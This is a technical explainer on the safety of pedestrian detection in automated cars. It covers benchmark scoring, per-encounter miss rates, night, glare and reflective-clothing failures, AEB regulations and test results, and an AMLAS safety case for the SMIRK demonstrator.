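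Other researchers weight each error by the harm it could do. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene in which a detector found five of nine road users. The detector's precision, the share of its boxes that were correct, was 100 percent, but its safety score was zero because it missed a cyclist the car might have hit. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines how soon a collision could happen with how badly it would injure someone, and gives the worst error 16 times the weight of an ordinary one.

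Criticality weights also need checking. Gamerdinger and colleagues treat a pedestrian as fully critical within a radius that depends on the pedestrian's speed. For someone walking, the radius is about 5 to 6 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than half a second.

### From one frame to a whole encounter

A moving car records a pedestrian in many successive images, or frames. Missing the pedestrian in some frames is acceptable if the car's software has a usable track of them by the last moment at which the car can still stop. Over a whole encounter, a pedestrian counts as missed if the software has no usable track by that moment.

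Suppose a detector misses people in 10 percent of frames, and the car has ten frames to detect each person. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss a person in all ten frames once in 10 billion encounters. Suppose instead that one person in 100 is wearing something that makes the detector miss them in every frame, and that it misses everyone else in 9.1 percent of frames. The miss rate per frame is still 10 percent, but the car now fails to detect one person in 100, which is 100 million times as many.

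Real errors are closer to the second case, because a person's coat, the background and the light hardly change in a tenth of a second. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how this affects tracking, using the example of a vehicle that a detector lost for three frames and then found again. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5 percent, its estimated probability that the vehicle is still there falls to 11 percent after the third miss, compared with 87.5 percent if it allows for persistent misses. A tracker that treats misses as independent may therefore drop a pedestrian who is still in the road.

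*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often a LiDAR detector's per-frame misses could make a car hit a stopped vehicle when approaching at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes ten frames a second, and the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, another five frames without braking lead to a crash. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in about 5 percent of test frames. If misses are independent, such a sequence happens in at most one approach in 10,000, allowing for sampling error.

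Almost 90 percent of that figure comes from crowded scenes, although these made up only 3.5 percent of the data. The detector did no worse in them, but Salay and colleagues had only 67 crowded frames to test it on, so they had to allow for a much larger sampling error. They also assumed one such approach every 500 m, which puts the upper limit on the crash rate at one crash in about 5,000 km. This limit is not a prediction, but it shows how little safety can be guaranteed when a detector gets 95 percent of frames right, even on the favourable assumption that its errors in different frames are independent. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses one once will probably keep missing it. The same is probably true of unusual pedestrians.

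Simulations confirm that the timing of misses matters. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) fed artificial errors to Apollo, an open-source driving system. When Apollo followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle in more than about 75 percent of frames did not reduce crashes further, and the length of the longest gap in detection mattered far more. When a pedestrian crossed the road, even brief losses were dangerous if they erased the track. When Apollo lost the track in about half of all frames, it could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, much as in the Tempe crash.

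A run of misses before the first detection is also worse than the same number of misses scattered over the encounter. Suppose a person is in view for 30 frames at ten frames a second, and a detector misses ten of them. If those are the first ten, the detection comes a full second late, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time. *CaTDet* (2018) defines delay as the number of frames before the first detection. Mao, Yang and Dally used a similar measure in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) and found that most methods designed for video greatly increased the delay, while average precision, the usual score for object detectors, hardly changed.

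### Cases that the scoring rules handle badly

The table compares how a benchmark and a car's safety engineer would count five difficult cases.

| Case | CityPersons score | Consequence for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user not detected | Ignored | Miss |
| Crouching child not detected | Ignored | Miss |
| Figure on a poster detected as a person | Ignored | False alarm if the car brakes |
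| Reflection detected as a person | Ignored | False alarm at that position |
| Person placed 10 m too far away | Correct detection | Miss, unless corrected in time |

CityPersons defines a pedestrian as someone walking, running or standing. It classes wheelchair users as sitting people and crouching children as people in unusual postures. The standard score excludes both categories, so a detector that missed every wheelchair user could still rank first. Even if the score included crouching children, the 190-pixel minimum would mean that a child crouching to a height of 70 cm counted as background until they were within 9 m of the camera.

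A detector can also miss a person because of how they move, and tests on single images cannot reveal this kind of miss. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise even when no part is broken. In the example, detection software ignores a person on a skateboard because the person moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

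The annotators marked posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as regions to ignore. This is fair for comparing detectors, since a poster does show a person, but it means the score doesn't show whether a car would brake for a life-size advertisement on the back of a bus. A reflection in a shop window is harder to judge because it comes from a real person nearby, perhaps one hidden from the camera by a parked van. Good software would treat the reflection as a reason for caution without placing a person behind the glass.

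CityPersons compares boxes only within the image, so the person placed 10 m too far away counts as a correct detection. If a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road starts an emergency stop when its system places this person 20 m away, the person is really only 10 m away. The car would hit them at about 41 km/h. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups such errors with misses because in both cases the system may treat a dangerous situation as safe. The same error at 80 m does no harm if the software corrects it as the car approaches.

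Benchmarks that compare 3D boxes have the opposite problem. If a detector puts a person's box in the wrong place, they count both a miss and a false alarm, however far away the person is. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) argues that this penalises otherwise reasonable camera detections, and proposes a score that tolerates errors in distance up to a set limit. This score is useful for comparing camera detectors, but a safety engineer must derive the limit from the car's braking distance. Salay and colleagues cite a far stricter requirement for a car at a crossing, where the system must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm.

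### Checking which conditions the evidence covers

Even a well-designed score can be computed on the wrong images. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (August 2026), by Hüger of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes a procedure to reveal this problem, called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). A slice is a named subset of the test data, such as night scenes or small pedestrians.

Engineers first list dangerous conditions, including some suggested by a language model, whose suggestions they review. They write a simple rule for recognising each condition, such as low average brightness for night, and the images that match a rule form a slice. A slice gets a higher weight if a miss would do more harm, if the condition is more common or harder for the detector, or if good average results might make people trust the system too much. Hüger gave a weight of 0.23 to pedestrians near vehicles,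 who may be partly hidden, 0.19 to night, 0.15 to small or distant pedestrians and 0.11 to glare. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices. The engineers examine the images with the highest scores and report the number of images in each slice alongside the results.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 images with YOLOv8n, a small general-purpose detector, and selected 200 images for examination. Of the images RISC selected, 98.5 percent belonged to a risk slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian, compared with 34.0 percent of randomly selected images.

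That improvement looks more impressive than it is because only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any slice, so a random selection could be expected to reach no more than about 37 percent. Nearly every image in a slice contained a miss, whichever way Hüger selected it. The detector missed a smaller share of people in the RISC selection, 87.3 percent against 95.5 percent. One likely reason is that the rules for labelling pedestrians as small or partly hidden relied on the detector's own output. An image in which the detector missed everyone could not receive either label, so the procedure could overlook some of the worst failures. Hüger acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share weaknesses. The remedy is to label slices another way, such as with human annotation or LiDAR.

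The 1,000 images included only two from night scenes and three with glare. RISC selected both night images but none with glare, because more than 200 images with small pedestrians scored higher. A simple hand-written selection rule had found all three glare images. Hüger suggests reserving a quota for each slice, which would prevent this, but no selection method can make up for images that nobody recorded. Two images provide almost no evidence about detection at night, when most US pedestrian deaths happen. RISC requires the developer to report this shortage of night images, which an average alone would hide.

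### What a benchmark score can support

Developers can use benchmark scores to compare detectors on the same images under the same rules. This helps them choose between designs or notice that a new version has become worse. The scores can also be enough to reject a detector if it regularly misses clearly visible people within braking distance, at a threshold the car could use.

A good score cannot establish that a car will rarely hit anyone. A car whose detector has a LAMR of 9 percent may miss far fewer than nine of every 100 people it meets, because many of the misses counted are distant people whom the car would detect later. But it may miss a far larger share of wheelchair users or people in dark clothing, and this would not be visible in the score. To argue that the car is safe, a developer needs the miss rate per encounter, at the threshold the car uses, for everyone it might hit. The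 developer also needs separate figures for each condition in the ODD, with the number of encounters behind each one.

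## Conditions in which working cameras miss people

A car can miss a pedestrian while every part of it works as designed, as in the Tempe crash. The international standard ISO 26262 doesn't cover such cases, because it deals with faults in electrical and electronic parts, such as a broken camera cable or a corrupted memory cell. They fall under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, meaning limits of a system that can cause harm although no part is broken. Engineers call this subject safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It also includes foreseeable misuse, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. One example is a driver who trusts a supervised system so much that they stop watching the road.

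The two standards call for different evidence. For its most demanding class of hazards, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can support that figure with known component failure rates. A camera that meets the target will still miss people in thick fog, and component failure rates don't include those misses.

A functional insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition exposes it. A camera's limited dynamic range rarely matters under an overcast sky, but it can cause the car to miss a pedestrian who has the low sun behind them. An assessor therefore needs to know which triggering conditions occur within the ODD, how often the car will encounter them, and how many people it misses in those conditions.

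### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crossing in daylight | Area 2: low sun behind a pedestrian |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd costume that the detector happens to handle | Area 3: clothing that nobody has tested and that defeats the detector |

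Developers reduce Area 2 by improving the system or narrowing the ODD. They reduce Area 3 by searching for unknown hazards, which move to Area 2 once found. They can never establish that Area 3 is empty, so a safety argument has to include an estimate of what remains in it.

One way to find these conditions is to list everything that can spoil a camera's image. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, list 22 such factors in five groups: differences between individual cameras, ageing, use, environment, and interaction with the rest of the car. Each factor has a few possible states; a lens scratch, for example, may be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The researchers then combine the states within each group, leave out impossible combinations, and attach a requirement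 to each remaining situation. One requirement is that, in the given situation, a car 50 m from a crossing must correctly locate the pedestrians on or near the crossing.

This produces 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations for the five groups, or 252 in all. Combining the groups with one another would produce about 81 million, far too many to test. But some of the worst conditions are combinations across groups. For example, low sun is most harmful when it shines through a scratched lens, which combines a saturated sensor from the environment group with scratches from the use group. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave it to later work to choose which combinations to test first. Their list also describes only the camera, not what pedestrians wear or how they move, so engineers have to look for those conditions on the road, in crash reports and in experiments.

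### Darkness

On an unlit road, an ordinary camera depends on the car's headlights. The light that reaches a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance, so each pixel showing their coat receives a quarter as much light when they are twice as far away. If the beam is equally strong in both directions, a coat that reflects 5 percent of the light looks as dim at 20 m as a white coat that reflects 80 percent does at 80 m. Low beams put even less light on distant pedestrians because they point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers.

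Automatic emergency braking (AEB) for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crash rates by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). To investigate, the institute drove eight small SUVs from model years 2019 to 2022 towards a pedestrian dummy on a covered track in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* explains that IIHS chose cars with different sensors. Some had one camera, some had two, some had a camera and a radar, and the Volkswagen Taos had only a radar. Performance generally declined in the dark, except in the Taos, because radar does not need light. The cars also differed in headlights and software, so the test cannot establish how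 much of the difference between them came from their sensors.

The US regulator, NHTSA, published more detailed results for six newer cars, each with a camera and a radar: a Nissan Pathfinder, Hyundai Ioniq 5, Toyota Corolla Hybrid, BMW iX, Ford F-150 Lightning and Mazda CX-90. The table shows how many avoided the dummy at the highest speed in each test.

| Position of the dummy | Highest speed | Daylight | High beams | Low beams |
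|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | 60 km/h | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Standing in the lane | 55 km/h | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Walking along the lane | 65 km/h | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

With high beams the cars did nearly as well as in daylight, so most of the failures at night came from too little light on the dummy, which better headlights can partly correct. With low beams, the cars also seemed to do better when the dummy was crossing the road. The Nissan avoided the crossing dummy at 60 km/h but the standing one at no more than 20 km/h. The Ford avoided the crossing dummy at 50 km/h and the standing one at 30 km/h. This may be because their software gives little weight to stationary radar echoes, as older systems did.

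Radar clearly did not stop these cars from performing worse with pedestrians in the dark, but it may have done so with other vehicles. When NHTSA replaced the pedestrian with a stationary dummy car, the Hyundai, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota performed almost the same by night as by day. A car is larger than a person, has reflectors and returns a much stronger radar echo, and any of these could account for the difference. A good result at night with a vehicle ahead is therefore poor evidence of how a car will perform with a pedestrian.

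### Glare and fog

Glare and fog both hide people by reducing contrast, the difference in brightness between a person and their background. When the sun shines into a camera, some of its light scatters in the lens and windscreen and adds a roughly even haze to the image. If the road behind a pedestrian has a brightness of 100 units and their coat 50, the difference is half the road's brightness. If scattered light adds 400 units to both, the difference is still 50 units, but that is only a tenth of the road's brightness in the image. Dirt on the windscreen scatters more light and thickens the haze. Oncoming headlights cause the same kind of haze at night.

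In fog by day, contrast falls with distance R as

C = C₀ · exp(−3·R/V)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and V is the visibility. With a visibility of 50 m, a person 20 m away keeps 30 percent of their contrast, and a person 38 m away keeps 10 percent. Those are the distances in which a car doing 50 km/h can stop on a dry and on a slippery road. The camera fares better here than LiDAR, but its image of the more distant person may be too faint for a detector trained mostly in clear weather.

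Very little public evidence shows how real cars perform in glare or in rain and fog, partly because official tests avoid these conditions. The US standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, excludes rain and fog from its test conditions. It also excludes driving within 25 degrees of the sun's direction when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon, which is when glare is worst. This is common for commuters driving west on winter afternoons. NHTSA has investigated crashes in glare and fog involving Teslas, which rely on cameras alone.

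### Reflective clothing

Clothing intended to make people easier to see is the clearest recent example of an unexpected triggering condition. In tests published in January 2025, IIHS drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road at a right angle. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips arranged like those on a road worker's uniform. The researchers repeated the runs without road lighting, with 10 lux on the crosswalk, and with the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

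| Car | Forward sensors | Runs in which it hit the dummy | With reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | Camera and radar | 84% | Hit every time |
| Mazda CX-5 | Camera and radar | 88% | Hit every time |
| Subaru Forester | Two cameras | One run | Hit once |

Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* gives the overall percentages and reports that the Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all for the dummy with reflective strips, regardless of the lighting. The Honda also hit the dummy in the reflective jacket every time, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025). The Forester's only collision happened with the strips at 10 lux, after it had slowed by more than 80 percent, according to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*. It therefore struck the dummy at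 less than 5 mph (8 km/h).

Reflective clothing can explain only some of the collisions. If IIHS ran each combination of clothing and lighting equally often, the two reflective outfits made up half of the Honda's runs. To reach 84 percent overall, the car must also have hit the dummy in about two thirds of the runs with plain black or white clothing. By the same calculation, the Mazda hit the dummy in more than four fifths of the runs without reflective strips.

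IIHS did not establish why the strips had this effect. The strips reflect headlight beams straight back towards the car, so the camera may record several very bright bands and an almost black body, an image rare in training data. AutoInformed's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* notes that the dummies in the institute's standard tests wear black shirts and blue trousers, so developers also had little reason to test for this effect. In those tests, the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating for night performance and the Forester the highest.

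The result also shows that adding a radar does not in itself protect a road worker at night. Reflective strips hardly change a dummy's radar echo, yet the two cars with radar did worst and the car with only cameras did best. Either the radars did not detect the dummy or the software did not brake unless the camera also detected it. Three cars are too few to compare camera-only designs with camera-and-radar designs in general, and their makers may have changed the software since.

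### People behind parked cars

No camera can detect a child who is completely hidden, so avoiding a collision depends on how much time remains once the child appears. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide passes a row of parked cars at a distance of 1 m, and a child walks out at 5 km/h into the middle of its path. The child walks 1.9 m in view, which takes 1.4 seconds. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and a dry road, the car can stop in time from speeds up to about 48 km/h. If the child runs out at 10 km/h, the time halves, and the limit falls to about 14 km/h.

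Better detection can shorten the delay but cannot increase the time available. To protect running children, a car must slow down beside parked cars before anyone appears. Indirect radar echoes are too unreliable to replace slowing down.

In NHTSA's test of this situation, a child dummy emerges at 5 km/h from behind parked vehicles in daylight. The BMW, Ford and Toyota avoided it at up to 50 km/h, the highest speed tested, and the other three vehicles at up to 40 km/h. These results are close to the best the geometry permits. The test does not include a running child, so the results provide no evidence about that case.

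A detector may also miss a person who is partly hidden, even though the camera has captured them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. Parked cars hide the lower body. The study tested detectors that used only camera images, and it measured misses in single images rather than over whole encounters.

### Children and skin tone

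*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, a 2023 study by Li, Chen and colleagues, drew wide attention. The researchers ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images in which they had labelled people's apparent age, gender and skin tone. Detection rates were about 20 percentage points higher for adults than for children, and 7.5 points higher for people with light skin than for people with dark skin. In a later revision, titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the gap for children remained at about 20 points, but the researchers no longer singled out skin tone in their summary of results.

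The evidence on age was stronger from the start. The researchers had about 20,000 age labels but only about 3,500 for skin tone, since skin is often hard to make out in a street image. The gap for children also has a physical cause, because children are shorter and appear smaller in the image. With the camera described earlier, a detector that needs a person to be 60 pixels tall can find a 1.7 m adult up to 70 m away but a 1.2 m child only up to 49 m away. It would therefore miss the child in an image taken from 60 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h would still have room to stop after detecting the child at 49 m, so the gap per encounter may be much smaller than the gap per image. The later detection could matter at higher speeds or beside parked cars.

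Differences in detection between skin-tone groups are harder to interpret because the groups may also have differed in clothing, posture, distance or lighting. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that posture affects detection, so a comparison that does not match people for posture can mistake its effect for that of skin tone. This finding weakens confidence in the 7.5-point figure but does not refute it, because their study did not measure skin tone. All these studies used camera images alone, and none tested a complete car, with or without radar. A track test by day and by night, using dummies that differ only in skin tone, would provide much better evidence.

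Researchers have designed printed images, known as adversarial patterns, that can hide the person wearing or carrying them from a detector by lowering its confidence that a person is there. These patterns usually work best against the detector they were designed for, and less well when the distance, viewing angle or light changes. Few pedestrians have any reason to hide from an approaching car, so deliberate attacks are a smaller concern here than in surveillance. The patterns matter to safety engineers mainly because they show that a detector can depend on details a human would ignore. Ordinary clothing might occasionally have a similar effect. Most of this research concerns cameras alone. A radar would not react to a printed pattern, but it would help only if the software could brake without a camera detection.

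### What the official tests demand

Regulators and rating organisations test only some of these conditions. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) for pedestrians on new light vehicles. UN Regulation 152 sets the minimum standard in the European Union and many other countries. The EU has required AEB for pedestrians on all new cars since July 2026. The European programme Euro NCAP rates cars for buyers, and carmakers may legally sell cars that do badly in its tests.

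| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 | Euro NCAP, 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test speeds | From 10 km/h up to 50–65 km/h, depending on the scenario | 20–60 km/h | Up to 60 km/h for crossing pedestrians |
| Lighting | Daylight, and darkness with high and low beams | Daylight | Daylight and darkness |
| Pass criterion | No contact | No contact at lower speeds, reduced impact speed at higher ones | Points, with partial credit for slowing down |

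FMVSS 127 is the strictest of the three at night. Its dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux of ambient light, far less than on a lit street. UN Regulation 152 requires at least 2,000 lux for its pedestrian test, which means daylight. It forbids the system from switching off or drastically changing its behaviour in other conditions, but sets no performance level for them. A car can therefore gain approval without braking for a pedestrian dummy in the dark. Euro NCAP's night tests partly fill this gap because manufacturers compete for good ratings. Its 2026 protocol varies some standard scenarios, which makes it harder to tune a car to one set-up.

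Carmakers do not yet have to comply with FMVSS 127. When they asked NHTSA to reconsider it, the agency corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test in November 2024 and refused most other requests. The industry's US association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed the two-year delay to September 2031, and a delay to September 2032 for small manufacturers. It is inviting comments for 60 days after official publication, including on whether carmakers can meet the requirements and how often cars brake unnecessarily. The 2029 deadline remains law until the agency adopts the change.

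Land Line reports that NHTSA justified the proposed delay by saying some vehicles could otherwise fail the standard and become illegal to sell. The carmakers' association had told the court that the rule was practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary. The group found it especially hard to understand while the government was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

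NHTSA's own tests give each side some support. The Toyota Corolla met every pedestrian requirement, but the other five cars each failed some pedestrian tests. In the standard's tests with a vehicle ahead, all six cars touched the target at least once. The Corolla did so in three of the five runs in which the vehicle ahead braked from 80 km/h, at no more than about 5 km/h each time. The case for more time is therefore stronger for the vehicle tests than for the pedestrian tests.

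### Meeting the night requirements with cameras alone

FMVSS 127 does not require any particular sensor. NHTSA expects carmakers to comply mainly by improving their software. Its cost estimate assumes that only 5 percent of new vehicles will lack the necessary hardware and need a radar, which it estimates costs about five times as much per vehicle as the software. The agency first assumed that software alone would be enough, and added the radar after carmakers objected. It did not test whether the vehicles in that 5 percent could comply with cameras alone.

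Subaru provides the best public evidence that cameras can pass a demanding night test without radar. The Forester earned a top rating, and IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, which covers the first night tests the institute published, reports the second-highest rating for two larger Subaru models. Subaru's EyeSight system measures distance with a pair of cameras. It cannot compensate for a lack of light, so its success also depends on the headlights and on how well the cameras work in low light.

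The Forester's results in the clothing tests cover speeds only up to 40 km/h. FMVSS 127 requires a car driving on low beams at up to 65 km/h to avoid a person walking along the lane. At 65 km/h, a car needs about 31 m to stop on a dry road, compared with 13 m at 40 km/h, and its headlights deliver less than a fifth as much light to a person at 31 m as at 13 m. Of the six cars NHTSA tested, only the Corolla passed this test. All six had radar, so the results don't show whether a camera-only car would pass.

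### What a pass proves

A car that passes one of these tests has avoided a few dummies in particular clothes, at set speeds, on a dry track. A small change in the test can alter the result. The 2022 Nissan Pathfinder was one of four vehicles to earn the highest rating in the first IIHS night tests. When NHTSA tested the 2023 model in the dark, the car hit a dummy walking along its lane at every speed tested, with both low and high beams. The rating alone gave buyers no reason to expect this, although the model years and criteria differ. IIHS gives credit for slowing down, while NHTSA counts any contact as a failure.

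The tests also leave out many of the pedestrians and road conditions that cars encounter. FMVSS 127 uses a child dummy only in daylight, and none of its pedestrian tests includes a wheelchair, reflective clothing, rain or glare. It requires AEB to respond to pedestrians at up to 73 km/h (45 mph) but tests it at no more than 65 km/h (40 mph). In 2019, 47 percent of the pedestrians killed by the front of a car or light truck died on roads with a speed limit of 45 mph or more. Passing the tests is not direct evidence that a car would stop in time at those speeds.

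## Building a safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case is a developer's explanation of how many pieces of evidence together support the claim that a car is safe enough on real roads. A track test in which the car avoids a dummy provides only one of those pieces.

### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

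The claim is a statement that someone could dispute, for example that a car driving at up to 70 km/h on rural roads by day brakes in time for anyone standing in its lane. The argument breaks this into smaller claims: that the detector finds the person at least 72 m away, which is the stopping distance on a slippery road, that the tracker does not lose them, and that the brakes deliver the expected force. Evidence, such as test results and inspection records, supports the smallest claims. The argument also relies on unproven assumptions, such as that the windscreen is clean. If an assumption is false, the claim may be false even though every test result is correct.

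Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in a standard format, Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, the evidence is at the bottom, and the assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them. A reviewer can pick any claim and check what supports it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Each of its six stages ends by producing part of the safety argument.

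1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet. In York's example, the component must identify people on or close to a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 m away. If a watching human or a component without machine learning provides a backup, the engineers may ask less of the network. The argument assumes that the vehicle's own requirements are correct, and the rest of the vehicle's safety case has to show that they are.
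2. **Requirements.** The engineers translate this into properties they can measure in the network's output. Some concern performance, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 93 percent. Others concern robustness, such as doing so in any light within the ODD.
3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The team divides them into development data for training, internal test data for comparing candidate networks, and verification data that the developers never see. If developers knew which verification images defeated the network, they could fix those images without fixing the underlying weakness.
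4. **Learning.** The developers train candidate networks, record the reasons for their choices and select one.
5. **Verification.** Other engineers test the chosen network on the verification data, with at least one check for every requirement.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network in the full system, tests it in realistic scenarios and records the errors it expects, so that other parts of the vehicle can deal with them.

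A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the network fails verification in low sun, for example, the team may have to collect more images or revise the requirement.

### SMIRK, from hazard to requirement

Carmakers seldom publish a complete safety case, so the best public example is a research demonstrator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a commercial driving simulator. They published the software, the data and a full AMLAS safety case for the part that recognises pedestrians. They stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

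SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road between open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even so, the AMLAS safety case required 34 documents and other items.

The team identified two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. A miss is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. This reasoning would not apply to a driverless car, where no driver could brake after a miss.

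A single system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split it into two requirements for the machine-learning component:

- It must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision.
- It must reject objects that do not resemble the people in its training data.

The four-second limit is easy to justify because at 70 km/h the car covers 78 m in that time, slightly more than it needs to stop on a slippery road.

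The team then set six numerical targets, four of which limit misses and false alarms. The other two require the component to place people within 50 cm of their true position and to process at least ten images a second. To meet the robustness requirements, it must also recognise people whatever their size, appearance or upright pose. SMIRK does not have to recognise people sitting or lying on the road.

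### From requirements to data

Each data requirement follows from one of these. For example, the network must recognise people of any size, so the images had to include every type of pedestrian in the ODD, at distances from 10 to 100 m.

The simulator had eight human figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The team moved each of them through 616 scenarios, varying speed, direction and distance. It also moved five geometric shapes across the road to test for ghost braking.

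| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Two men and a woman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | A man and a woman | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | A woman, the boy, the construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The training data therefore contained no children or construction workers, which makes the verification a fair test of whether the network can recognise unfamiliar people. It also means that only the three sets together cover every type of pedestrian.

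The developers trained YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used detector, and needed a score for selecting the best trained model. The software's default score gives most weight to how tightly the boxes fit. Borg and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that requires only an IoU of 0.5, because reviewers could understand it more easily. They advise teams to agree on this score early, since it determines which errors matter most. They then set the confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave one false positive per 1,000 images on part of the development data.

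### What the tests found

Engineers from a company that had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 verification images. The table compares the results with the four targets for misses and false alarms.

| Measure | Target | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| People missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
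| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The engineers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but it did not meet the last one as written. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of sequences, whereas the results table in the safety case uses a limit of 3 percent. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets the 1 percent limit but produces too many false positives, so neither version meets all four written targets.

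The first row understates the detection rate, because the engineers divided by all images, including those that showed only a shape. SMIRK with its anomaly detector found the person in 98.0 percent of the images that contained a person within 80 m.

Many of the false positives would not have caused ghost braking either, because their boxes overlapped a real person, but too little to count as correct. Borg and colleagues report that this scoring rule confused newcomers to the project and recommend teaching everyone involved what the measures mean.

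The next table shows the share of people missed in separate groups of images, calculated from the engineers' counts. The first two rows cover the stated distances, and the others cover all distances.

| Group | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Partly outside the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
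| Woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Boy | 6.1% | 6.4% |

More than nine in ten of SMIRK's misses of the boy occurred beyond 80 m, where a 1.2 m child is less than 14 pixels tall in its low-resolution images. Within 80 m, SMIRK missed him in only 0.6 percent of images. The results for people partly outside the image are weak evidence of how well SMIRK detects people behind parked cars, because the roads in its images have no parked cars.

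The results for the construction worker are more worrying. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of these were images of the worker. Borg and colleagues label this group "male pedestrians", but he was the only man in the verification data. The anomaly detector probably rejected him because he looked unlike the three adults in the training images. An anomaly detector intended to stop the car from braking for strange objects can therefore also stop it from braking for people who look unlike those in its training data.

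The team also tested the complete system in simulated drives. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and direction, so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 drives and avoided the pedestrian in 23. It never braked in another 13 drives with shapes instead of pedestrians. It also passed when the team repeated the drives with small random changes.

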